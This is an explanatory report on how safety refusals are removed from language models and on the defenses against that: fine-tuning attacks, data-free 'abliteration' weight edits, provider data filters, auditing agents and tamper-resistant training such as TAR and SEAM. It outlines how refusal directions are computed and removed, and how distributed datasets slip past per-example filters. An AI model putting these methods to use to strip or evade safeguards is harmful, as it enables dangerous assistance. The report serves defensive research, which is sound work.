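# Defenses that assume attackers need harmful data, and how they hold against data-free weight edits

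## What an attacker needs: data, training and access to the weights

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train these models to decline requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. This trained behavior, called refusal, is one of the main safeguards on a model, and researchers have spent several years looking for ways to stop people from removing it. Many of the defenses they have proposed assume that an attacker can remove refusal only by training the model further on examples of harmful answers. Some of these defenses screen out the examples, while others prepare the model before release so that training on them fails.

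Since 2024, attackers have also been able to compute a change to a model's weights from the model's own internal activity and apply it directly, without harmful answers or training. This is commonly called abliteration, though "data-free weight edit" describes it better. Making harmful examples scarce or useless does not by itself stop such an edit, so whether a defense still works depends on which of the attacker's needs it blocks.

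### Weights, activations and levels of access

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. They stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they change with the text. Each layer, or stage of the calculation, produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for each fragment of the text.

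Who can see or change these numbers depends on how the developer offers the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from fully closed to fully open. Toward the closed end are hosted models, which people use by sending text through an application or a programming interface and getting text back, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the customer uploads. The customer can use the changed copy but cannot download it. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release.

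### How refusal gets into a model

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of chemistry, biology and programming, including dangerous parts, but does not consistently refuse requests. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, and developers add refusal at this stage. One technique, imitation, trains the model on harmful requests paired with written refusals, shifting the weights to make refusals more probable. Another, preference training, compares two answers to the same request and shifts the weights toward the better one, which for a harmful request is the refusal.

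Refusal data can be a small part of a model's training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses 91,642 harmful requests with refusals, which make up 4.2% of the training signal in the imitation stage. The preference stage adds only 1,758 pairs for harmful requests, because the unsafe half of each pair had to come from the model itself, and after the imitation stage the model never complied with most of the requests.

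The effect on behavior is still large. The developers of the Olmo 3 model family released checkpoints from successive stages of training, so outsiders can measure how often the model refuses at each stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful test requests. The rate was 3.0% after imitation training and 3.9% in the finished instruction-following model, so later training did not reduce it further.

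The choice of training method matters too. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same three base models in three ways: by plain imitation, by imitation of answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and by a preference method. The Llama-3.1-8B base model gave harmful answers to 65.5% of one set of test requests. Plain imitation reduced this to 34.3%, imitation with reasoning to 6.7% and the preference method to 1.2%. The preference method needed a somewhat different data set, so the comparison is not perfectly even. All three methods made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. It declined 6% of these harmless requests before training and between 34% and 60% afterwards. Any defense that strengthens refusal risks adding to this over-refusal.

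If a base model already answers two-thirds of a set of harmful requests before any attack, an attacker does not need to train it to answer those requests.

### Removing refusal by further training

A fine-tuning attack uses the same method for the opposite purpose. The attacker collects harmful requests, pairs each with an answer that gives the dangerous help, and trains the model on the pairs. This training lowers what Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, call the harmful loss, the model's average prediction error on harmful answers. It is usually calculated as the average of −log p over the fragments of those answers, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually comes next. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to raise p. Because an answer can only begin one way, refusals become less probable as compliant openings become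 more probable. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured this in five models and found that the probability of opening with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 before the attack to between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards.

The amount of data varies widely. Zloczower and colleagues trained on 9,000 harmful pairs to see what long training does to defended models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used 51 for their attack in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to raise one small model's rate of harmful answers above 70% on three test sets.

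Computing costs can also be low. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200, a result that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites. Hosted models were also vulnerable at the time. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples for less than 20 cents, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

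These prices are old, and the models were modest by present standards. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes serious hardware and skill, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they add that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and everyone else then needs only to download it.

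### Four requirements

An attacker may need harmful requests, harmful answers, computing power for training, and the weights, and some of these are much harder to get than others. Requests are easy to get because a question about making a nerve agent contains none of the instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues published 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but left out the answers because those would have been hazardous. Answers are harder to get because a model or someone who knows the subject has to write them, and a provider's filter can then look for them.

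| | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Computing power for training | The weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning attack | Yes | Yes, from about ten to thousands | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Yes | Yes, and the provider can inspect them | No, the provider supplies it for a fee | No |
| Data-free weight edit | Yes, a modest set, plus harmless requests | No | No, only enough to run and edit the model | Yes |

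"Data-free" is a loose name, because the edit does use data. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The attacker feeds these requests to the model, records the activations, and averages them within each group. The difference between the two averages is an estimate of the refusal direction, the direction among the activations on which refusal largely depends. A single calculation then removes that direction from the weights. The method needs neither harmful answers nor training to minimize a loss, and most defenses against fine-tuning try to deny or spoil those two things.

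An attacker who skips training still needs hardware that can load and run the model. Using eight high-end processors, Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but could not carry out the weight edit on it. Their software and equipment were the obstacle, not the method itself, but the result shows that the edit is not always easier than fine-tuning.

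The last column of the table matters most for hosted models. Data-free edits require access to the weights, so a company that keeps its weights private can ignore them, but it still has to worry about fine-tuning through its own service. This holds only as long as the weights stay private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

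Data-free edits are the clearest counterexample to the premise that attackers need harmful data, but even attackers who train the model can need less of it than the table suggests. Tse and colleagues cite work in which the safety-trained model, suitably prompted, wrote the harmful examples for its own retraining. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own answers and the training rewarded those that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero. This method requires requests and a way of scoring answers, but nobody has to supply the answers beforehand. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to give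 harmful answers.

### Eliciting knowledge and teaching it

Removing refusal is dangerous only if the model is capable of producing something harmful. A pretrained model already holds knowledge relevant to many harmful tasks, and fine-tuning attacks often only remove the refusal that kept users from getting it. Kuo and colleagues think the designers of fine-tuning defenses were wrong to assume that an attacker must teach the model harmful behavior.

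The measurements by Dombrowski and colleagues support them. They tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and tested compliance with open-ended harmful questions. For the multiple-choice questions, they took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so that a refusal could not hide what the model knew. On the biology questions, the original Llama 3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the stripped ones complied with up to 95%. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, whether the researchers had fine-tuned the model or edited it, and the 51 training examples could hardly have taught a model biology. The safeguards had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge. However, picking the right option is much easier than guiding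 someone through a failing experiment, so the result shows that the knowledge was present but not how useful it would be.

A data-free weight edit removes something from a model and adds nothing. As Tse and colleagues point out, nobody downstream can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to train it to acquire that knowledge, which requires data.

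Wallace and colleagues disabled refusal in gpt-oss and then, as a separate step, tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. For the second step they assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The biology data included laboratory protocols to which another model had added deliberate errors. The researchers note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of the data sets. Many biology scores rose, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols.

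An attacker needs harmful data to teach a model something new, but not to draw out what it already learned in pre-training. The more a model has learned in pre-training, the less an attacker has to teach it. In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% in the largest.

### Attack success rate and retained capability

The usual yardstick for an attack is its success rate:

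attack success rate = harmful test requests that the attacked model answers ÷ all harmful test requests

A judge, normally another language model, decides what counts as an answer. Kuo and colleagues used one that reads both the request and the response and outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate harmfulness. Some developers instead report the complement of the attack success rate, as the technical report on *Olmo 3* (2025) does with its refusal accuracy. TamperBench uses a grader called StrongREJECT, which scores each response from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is, so an average of 0.8 does not mean that the model answered 80% of the requests.

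An attack's success rate means little without the rate before the attack and the number of tries allowed. In experiments by Kuo and colleagues, an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 13% of one test set before the edit and 85% after it. But they tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant succeeded. This is a fair measure for an attacker who can keep all the variants and try them in turn, but it overstates the success of one who wants a single working model. For a defended version of the same model, the rate was 73% with all 96 variants and 58% with one variant chosen in advance.

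More importantly, the measure does not account for whether the attacked model is still capable. Zloczower and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a model that complies and remains capable, since a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense is useless. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the fine-tuning settings that made Qwen3-8B as harmful as possible by the grader's score, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore count an attack only if accuracy on that test falls by no more than a tenth of its original value.

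Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge test by its compliance rate to get what they call effective dangerous capability. A model with 80% accuracy that complies with 5% of requests scores 0.04, and the same model complying with 95% scores 0.76. The product is a rough estimate, and it is too high if a model is worse at truly dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place.

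By these fuller measures, the data-free edit looks worse for defenders than fine-tuning does, because it preserves more of the model's capability. Dombrowski and colleagues had a judge rate answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while edited models scored about the same as the originals. Multiple-choice accuracy had not revealed this difference, which is a reason to distrust any evaluation that checks capability with only one multiple-choice test. Kuo and colleagues found that the edit lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, an older relative of MMLU-Pro, from 68.0% to 67.0%. However, that score comes from a single edit and the 85% success rate from the best of 96, so the two figures do not describe the same attacked model. Researchers who are not studying attacks also rely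 on the edit leaving most capabilities intact. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) examines what users of different languages lose through safety training, and uses edited models to stand in for models without it.

A low attack success rate can mislead just as a high one can. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 for harmfulness in TamperBench, and the instruction-trained version scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the base model's poor understanding of instructions. A defense that damages a model will also lower its attack success rate, so nobody can tell from that rate alone whether the defense protected the model or damaged it.

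## Screening fine-tuning data: what the filters check and what tests of them show

A company that sells fine-tuning receives the customer's examples before training, so it can check them for harmful answers and refuse the job. It also runs the training, hosts the resulting model and delivers every answer, which gives it more chances to catch an attack. A company that publishes its weights gives up all of these chances.

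### What providers check

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. In 2025, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company screened the training data before each job for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the harmful content exceeded a set severity, the job failed and the customer received a message naming the categories. After training, Microsoft simulated conversations with the finished model and blocked its deployment if too many of its answers were harmful. Customers could not change the thresholds. If a customer paused a job partway, Microsoft also evaluated the partly trained model before anyone could deploy it.

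OpenAI has run similar checks. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) quote the company's rule for rejecting any dataset that "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The rule applies to the whole dataset, but the filter judges each example separately and counts the violations.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a test of the finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, instructions for self-harm and threatening harassment. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category and blocks the model from deployment if too many answers in any category fail. It also tells the customer which categories failed, which helps honest customers correct their data but gives an attacker some idea of what to change.

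Monitoring continues once the model is in use. Microsoft runs content filters and abuse-detection models alongside the OpenAI models it serves. It also analyzes prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns that suggest misuse, although some customers can apply to have this monitoring modified. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the safeguards OpenAI applies itself.

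OpenAI will soon have little fine-tuning data left to screen because it is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, on July 2 cut off those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and will take no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which is due on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Tessl, a software company that covered the change, attributes it to newer models needing less fine-tuning, so safety does not seem to be the reason. Microsoft has continued for longer, and announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o.

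### How much harmful text the filters catch

Gong, Ran and colleagues, in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025 NDSS security conference), tested four filters: OpenAI's Moderation API, Meta's LlamaGuard and LlamaGuard-3, and a small classifier called GPTFuzz. They gave each filter safe and unsafe examples of requests, answers, and web text of the kind used in pre-training. For requests and answers, they used 1,000 texts of each kind.

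The filters typically classified more than 90% of safe text correctly, but their results on unsafe text varied widely. The Moderation API was good at recognizing toxic web text and much worse at recognizing harmful requests and answers. GPTFuzz did well only on answers, and both versions of LlamaGuard did poorly on all three kinds of text. Abusive comments are probably recognizable by their wording, while a harmful answer in a training file may be a calm, well-organized set of instructions.

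The researchers then measured how much damage the missed examples could do. They ran two sets of harmful question-and-answer pairs through both the Moderation API and LlamaGuard, and from each set kept ten unsafe pairs that neither filter flagged. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on these pairs and tested them on 50 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-chat answered 2% of the requests before training, 65% after training on the ten pairs from one set, and 23% after training on the ten from the other. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 64% before training and about 90% after training on the pairs from either set.

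Without filtering, ten pairs sampled from the same two sets took Llama to 91% and 8%. So the filters reduced the damage from the first set, but the pairs they missed in the second did more harm than the unfiltered sample. With so few examples, the result depends heavily on which ones get through. OpenAI requires at least ten examples in a training file.

These models and filters date from 2023 and 2024, and newer filters may miss less. The experiment also simulates a provider that deletes the flagged examples and trains on the rest. Rejecting the whole file, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, is safer, unless the attacker can run the same filter first and submit only what passes. A provider therefore has reason to use a different filter from any it offers the public, and OpenAI may have done so. In August 2025, a user asked on the OpenAI Developer Community why the service had rejected a training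 file that had passed the public moderation tool.

### The limit of judging examples one at a time

Davies and colleagues argue that some attacks contain no individual example that even a better classifier could catch. They call a check pointwise if it judges each training example, or each exchange with the finished model, on its own. Providers' file screening and much of their monitoring are pointwise.

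The argument against pointwise filters, which judge each example separately, rests on two facts about fine-tuning services. Providers allow some requests that contain harmful text, because translating, summarizing or classifying it is legitimate work. And a model can answer most requests in several equally natural ways, so no particular choice of words looks suspicious. An attacker can therefore build a dataset in which every example is an acceptable request with an answer the original model might well have given, while the harmful information lies in how the examples relate to one another. A pointwise filter cannot reject these examples without rejecting the same exchanges from honest customers, so improving its accuracy does not help.

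Davies and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using multiple-choice questions about explosive devices and copyright theft. OpenAI's screening let the training data through. On 61 explosives questions not used in training, both versions of the attack scored 98.4%. The researchers then added two monitors, using o1-mini to look for policy violations and for anything suspicious. With every blocked answer counted as a failure, the two versions still scored 96.7% and 82.0%.

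The same monitors worked far better against two older attacks that disguise harmful text in a code. One fell from 62.3% to 16.4% and the other from 90.2% to 34.4%. A provider therefore has good reason to keep pointwise monitors even though they cannot stop every attack, because most attackers will not bother to make each example look natural.

The experiments also did not produce a model that writes out dangerous instructions. The model only picked one of four options, which conveys very little information. The researchers did not test free-form answers, and noted that extending the method to them might reduce the model's ability. They do not consider their attack the most practical one. They also assumed a monitor that checks each exchange without using earlier ones, so their result does not cover a provider that compares many examples or tracks a customer's behavior over time. Such comparisons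 are harder to make, because a training set can be very large and a customer can mix in any amount of harmless material.

Gong and colleagues and Stanford HAI both found that harmless-looking data can also weaken refusal. To know whether a fine-tuning job has damaged refusal, a provider has to examine the resulting model.

### Auditing the whole job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an auditing agent from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools for reading the training examples and questioning both the original model and the fine-tuned one. For example, the agent might notice an odd pattern in the data, ask both models a question in the same style, and compare the answers. When it has enough evidence, it gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score at which it blocks a model.

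The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier work and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. The attacks included coded messages, behavior that appears only after a trigger phrase, and a small amount of adversarial data mixed into an ordinary dataset. All 13 models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the attacks had evaded its existing defenses. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. It flagged some text in the dataset with 1% adversarial examples, including a musing on death, but none of the adversarial examples.

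Plain testing of the finished models was nearly as uninformative, because many of them refused ordinary harmful requests and complied only when a request took the form they had been trained to answer. The agent had to work out that form from the data before it could detect the damage. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, which gave them 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs.

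| What the agent could do | Attacks caught with no false alarms | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms | Attacks caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read examples and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
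| All of these, plus summaries of the dataset and a tool for running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Read examples and question both models, with one agent reviewing ten earlier audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result is a detection rate of 56.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But with 100 audits of harmless jobs, 1% is a single audit, and the detection rates in the first two columns depend heavily on one or two unusual scores. When the researchers added dataset summaries to the tools in the fourth row, detection at 1% false alarms dropped from 47.7% to 4.2%. Adding the code tool raised it to 56.2%. Given such large swings, the ranking of the tool sets seems uncertain. It seems more certain that agents that could adapt their questions to the suspected attack generally did better than a standard test.

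The detection rate is also an average over eight very different attacks. With the full set of tools, the agent caught each attack at least once, but it did worst on one that trained only on number sequences produced by a misaligned model. An attacker who knew which methods escaped detection most often would use one of them, and the average would no longer apply. The researchers tried and failed to distract the agent with misleading data, but they expect a sophisticated attacker could succeed.

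False alarms would be the larger practical problem for a provider. If one fine-tuning job in a thousand were an attack, an agent with the headline rates would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 jobs and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest customers. With so many false alarms for each attack caught, the agent's score is better used to select jobs for closer review than to block them automatically. An audit cost about $1 when the agent could only read examples and question the models, compared with about $120 for the average fine-tuning job in the study. That version caught only 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the better versions cost more.

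Some of the false alarms were partly justified. One harmless job trained a model on Kashmiri text, and the resulting model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither very helpful nor coherent. The customer in such a case has done nothing wrong, and the provider would do better to repair the model than to reject it.

Gong and colleagues tested a repair that briefly trains the fine-tuned model on 50 harmful requests, so that its internal representations of those requests return to what they were in the original model. After an attack with ten harmful training pairs, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 90% of the test requests, and the repair reduced this to zero. Ordinary retraining on 1,000 safe answers reduced it only to 64%. The repair was less complete after an attack with 100 pairs, where the rate fell from 86% to 26%. It did not help Mistral after the ten-pair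 attack, leaving the rate at about 80%, which the researchers attributed to the original model's weak refusal. The repair can restore only the refusal that the original model had, and the provider must be able to replace the customer's copy with the repaired one.

### Private weights as the condition for screening

A data-free weight edit bypasses all of these checks because it involves no file of harmful answers to filter and no fine-tuning job for an agent to audit. Whether that matters depends on who has the weights.

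A customer cannot make the data-free edit while the model's weights stay private. Gong and colleagues likewise assume that someone attacking a closed model can upload training data but cannot choose the training algorithm or its settings, or edit the model directly. These limits also rule out a method they devised, which trains the model on its internal representations of requests and needs no harmful answers. When the researchers had the weights, this method raised Llama-2-7B-chat's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 79%. Without the weights, attackers who want to change the model have to upload examples, and a filter can be useful at that point.

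The fine-tuned copy also has to stay private, because a customer who could download it could edit it even after it had passed every check. Microsoft does not allow customers to download models they fine-tune for its serverless service, where Microsoft runs the machines.

Screening fine-tuning data can't control what people do to a model once its weights are public or stolen. Hossain and colleagues point out that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning require control over the fine-tuning, so the publisher of an open-weight model can't enforce them. The publisher has to act before release, using methods such as tamper-resistant training or filtering the pre-training data. For example, OpenAI could screen the data customers used to fine-tune GPT-4.1, but it can't screen what people use to fine-tune its open-weight gpt-oss models.

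Microsoft announced in late 2025 that it also sells fine-tuning of open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B. Any screening of those jobs controls only what Microsoft trains and serves. A customer whose data Microsoft rejects can download the same model and train it elsewhere or edit it without training.

### Services that run models altered elsewhere

Many people who can download a large model cannot run it on their own equipment, so they rent computing power or use a company that hosts models. Some customers upload a complete set of altered weights, while others upload an adapter, a smaller file of changes that the host applies to a standard model. Customers can make either one before uploading it, and if they used a data-free edit, the host has no training data to inspect.

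The host has the altered model and can see how people use it. There is little public documentation of what hosts check in such uploads, and the better-documented checks cover other models, such as those Microsoft chose to offer in its catalog. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft also scans prominent models in that catalog for backdoors and tampering. Before adding DeepSeek's R1, Microsoft ran safety evaluations on the model and had testers try to make it misbehave. A malware scan would not reveal that a customer's uploaded model had lost its refusals, since the edit changes weights and adds no malicious code. The host would also learn little from a tampering test when the customer openly submits a modified model.

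Microsoft also offers a safety test that customers can run on their own applications. One model generates prompts meant to provoke harmful output, and another rates the responses. The test might well expose an edited model, but the customer has to provide the application, and an attacker has no reason to.

A host that ran such a test itself would probably catch a simple data-free edit. Standard harmful requests were poor at detecting attacks in the auditing study because many of the attacks stayed hidden until someone used the right trigger or code. An ordinary edit removes refusal for everyone, with no trigger, and Dombrowski and colleagues measured a jump in Llama 3's compliance that is large enough to detect with a few dozen questions. Egler and colleagues did not include an edited model among their eight attacks, so nobody has yet confirmed this with their method.

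A host that finds the edit might still reasonably accept the customer, because researchers such as Yoon and colleagues also use edited models. The host could then filter the model's answers as people use it. An output filter can work regardless of how the model stopped refusing harmful requests, because it checks only the answers, not the training data or the weights.

These safeguards work only while the customer stays with that host. Someone who has the edited weights can take them to a less careful company or run them at home. A small model runs on an ordinary computer, so a host's refusal barely hinders its owner. Refusal is a greater obstacle with the largest models, which need expensive hardware.

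## Training models to resist fine-tuning: the methods and their tests against fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training is one way for the publisher of an open-weight model to build in protection before release. The developer looks for weights that work normally in ordinary use but make a fine-tuning attack either fail or ruin the model. TAR, a prominent method, is designed to keep the model refusing after an attack. SEAM, another method, may not preserve the refusals, but it is designed so that an attack damages the model too badly for the attacker to gain anything.

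Both methods use gradients. The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight, giving how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient. A fine-tuning attack does this to lower the harmful loss, which is the model's prediction error on harmful answers.

### TAR: practicing the attack before release

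Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would, for up to 64 training steps.
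2. Measure how harmful the attacked copy has become.
3. Calculate how the starting weights should change to make the attacked copy less harmful.
4. Throw the copy away and make that change to the starting weights, together with a correction that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

The third step is the hard one because an exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every starting weight through dozens of training steps, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. The researchers instead treat the simulated attack as a fixed shift added to the starting weights. Any change to the starting weights then changes the attacked copy by the same amount, so they can calculate the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it to the starting weights. This shortcut comes from meta-learning, which usually looks for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly, but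 the researchers use it to find starting weights from which the model learns one kind of task badly.

The full objective is:

minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here θ denotes the starting weights, and attack(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack. E is the average over attacks drawn from A_train, a set the developer chooses. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR, calculated on a dataset D_TR, is low when the attacked model is safe. L_retain is low when the model, before any attack, still works well on D_retain, a dataset of harmless text. The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each loss counts.

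The part that preserves ordinary abilities is:

L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ0(x)‖² ]

The average now runs over harmless texts x. L_LM is the model's ordinary prediction error, h_θ(x) is its activations on the text, and θ0 is its weights before the tamper-resistance training. The second term sums the squared differences between the new and old activations, which discourages changes in how the model processes harmless text.

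L_TR depends on what the developer wants to protect. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues maximized entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next fragment of text. This kept the attacker's prediction error high throughout the simulated attack. It worked better than maximizing the prediction error directly, which made the error rise sharply in the first few steps and then fall as usual. For refusal, they used a preference loss, which is low when the attacked model favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

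### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

In 2023, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing" models that would be hard to adapt to harmful tasks, and tested the idea on an older, smaller kind of language model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) developed it for current models in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. They argue that earlier defenses only make an attack take more effort, because an attacker can still follow the gradient of the harmful loss and eventually succeed with more data or larger steps. They designed their method, SEAM, to make following that gradient ruin the model.

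The developer calculates two gradients at the current weights. One, g_a, is the gradient of the harmful loss, which an attacker would follow. The other, g_b, is the gradient of the prediction error on harmless requests with harmless answers. The self-destructive loss measures how far the two agree:

L_sd(θ) = cos(g_a, g_b) = (g_a · g_b) ÷ (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The dot product g_a · g_b multiplies the matching numbers in the two gradients and adds the results, and ‖g_a‖ and ‖g_b‖ are the gradients' lengths. The loss is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

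If an attacker takes one small step of size η against g_a, the model's error on harmless text changes by about −η (g_a · g_b). When the two gradients point in similar directions, the error falls, so the model also gets slightly better at harmless tasks. When they point in exactly opposite directions, the error rises by about η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖, so the step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless tasks.

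SEAM's complete loss has two more parts:

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α · L_up(θ) + β · L_sd(θ)

L_ul, the unlearning loss, is the harmful loss with a minus sign, so lowering it makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. An attacker then needs more training steps, and each additional step damages the model further. In practice, Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of the harmful loss to keep this term from wrecking the model while the defense is being trained. L_up, the utility preservation loss, is the prediction error on refusals of the same harmful requests. They set the multipliers α and β to 1 and 0.01 in their experiments. Minimizing L_sd exactly would require second derivatives across billions of weights, so they estimate its gradient by comparing g_a and g_b at slightly shifted weights.

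They also removed each part in turn. Without L_sd, attacks no longer damaged the model's general abilities. Without L_up, the defense itself left the model doing little better than guessing. Without L_ul, attacks did less damage than with the full method.

SEAM makes the two gradients oppose each other only at the starting weights. The formula does not keep them opposed after an attack has moved the model some distance away, so experiments are needed to show whether the damage continues. In TAR, by contrast, the developer measures harm at the attacked weights, but this requires simulating the attacks.

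### RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster

RepNoise trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, to try to remove the information an attack would recover. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal representations, so that the refusals survive the similar disturbance that harmful fine-tuning causes. Booster penalizes the model for how much a single training step on harmful examples would lower its loss on them, which makes it slower to learn from such examples.

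### Where harmful answers enter

TAR's refusal version uses harmful answers both to train the simulated attacker and in the preference loss, which compares them with refusals. SEAM uses them to compute both g_a and the unlearning loss. RepNoise needs them because it scrambles the model's activations on them, and Booster needs them to calculate the harmful loss and the effect of a step that lowers that loss. Vaccine is a partial exception. It trains on harmful requests paired with safe answers, but the disturbance it adds stands in for the effect of harmful fine-tuning.

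All five methods therefore prepare the model for someone who will train it. This is a sensible assumption about a fine-tuning attacker, and the TAR and RepNoise papers state it openly. For TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues specify an attacker who has the weights and enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning, and they leave other kinds of tampering to future work. The RepNoise paper likewise excludes attacks that edit the weights directly. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticizes the field for this focus, calling robustness to harmful fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. Data-free edits involve no such training, and they drew harmful answers from TAR and SEAM models when Kuo and colleagues tried them.

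In TAR's formula, attack(θ) could in principle be any change to the weights, including an edit, but A_train contained only fine-tuning runs. The choice of attacks in that set matters a great deal. An early version of TAR kept failing against one attack, which trained the model on harmless text first and then on biology text related to weapons. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to the set, the accuracy that the full attack recovered on dangerous biology questions fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The average over all their attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The developer can thus patch a known weakness, but the experiment also suggests that TAR protects best against attacks similar to those in A_train. SEAM doesn't let the developer substitute a different attack in this way, because its loss is built on the gradient from harmful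 answers.

### TAR's original claims and the retests

The first version of the TAR paper, in 2024, tested the method against 28 attacks and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas ordinary safeguards failed after a handful. Its main results concerned dangerous knowledge, measured with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy questions. The RepNoise paper had earlier reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful pairs.

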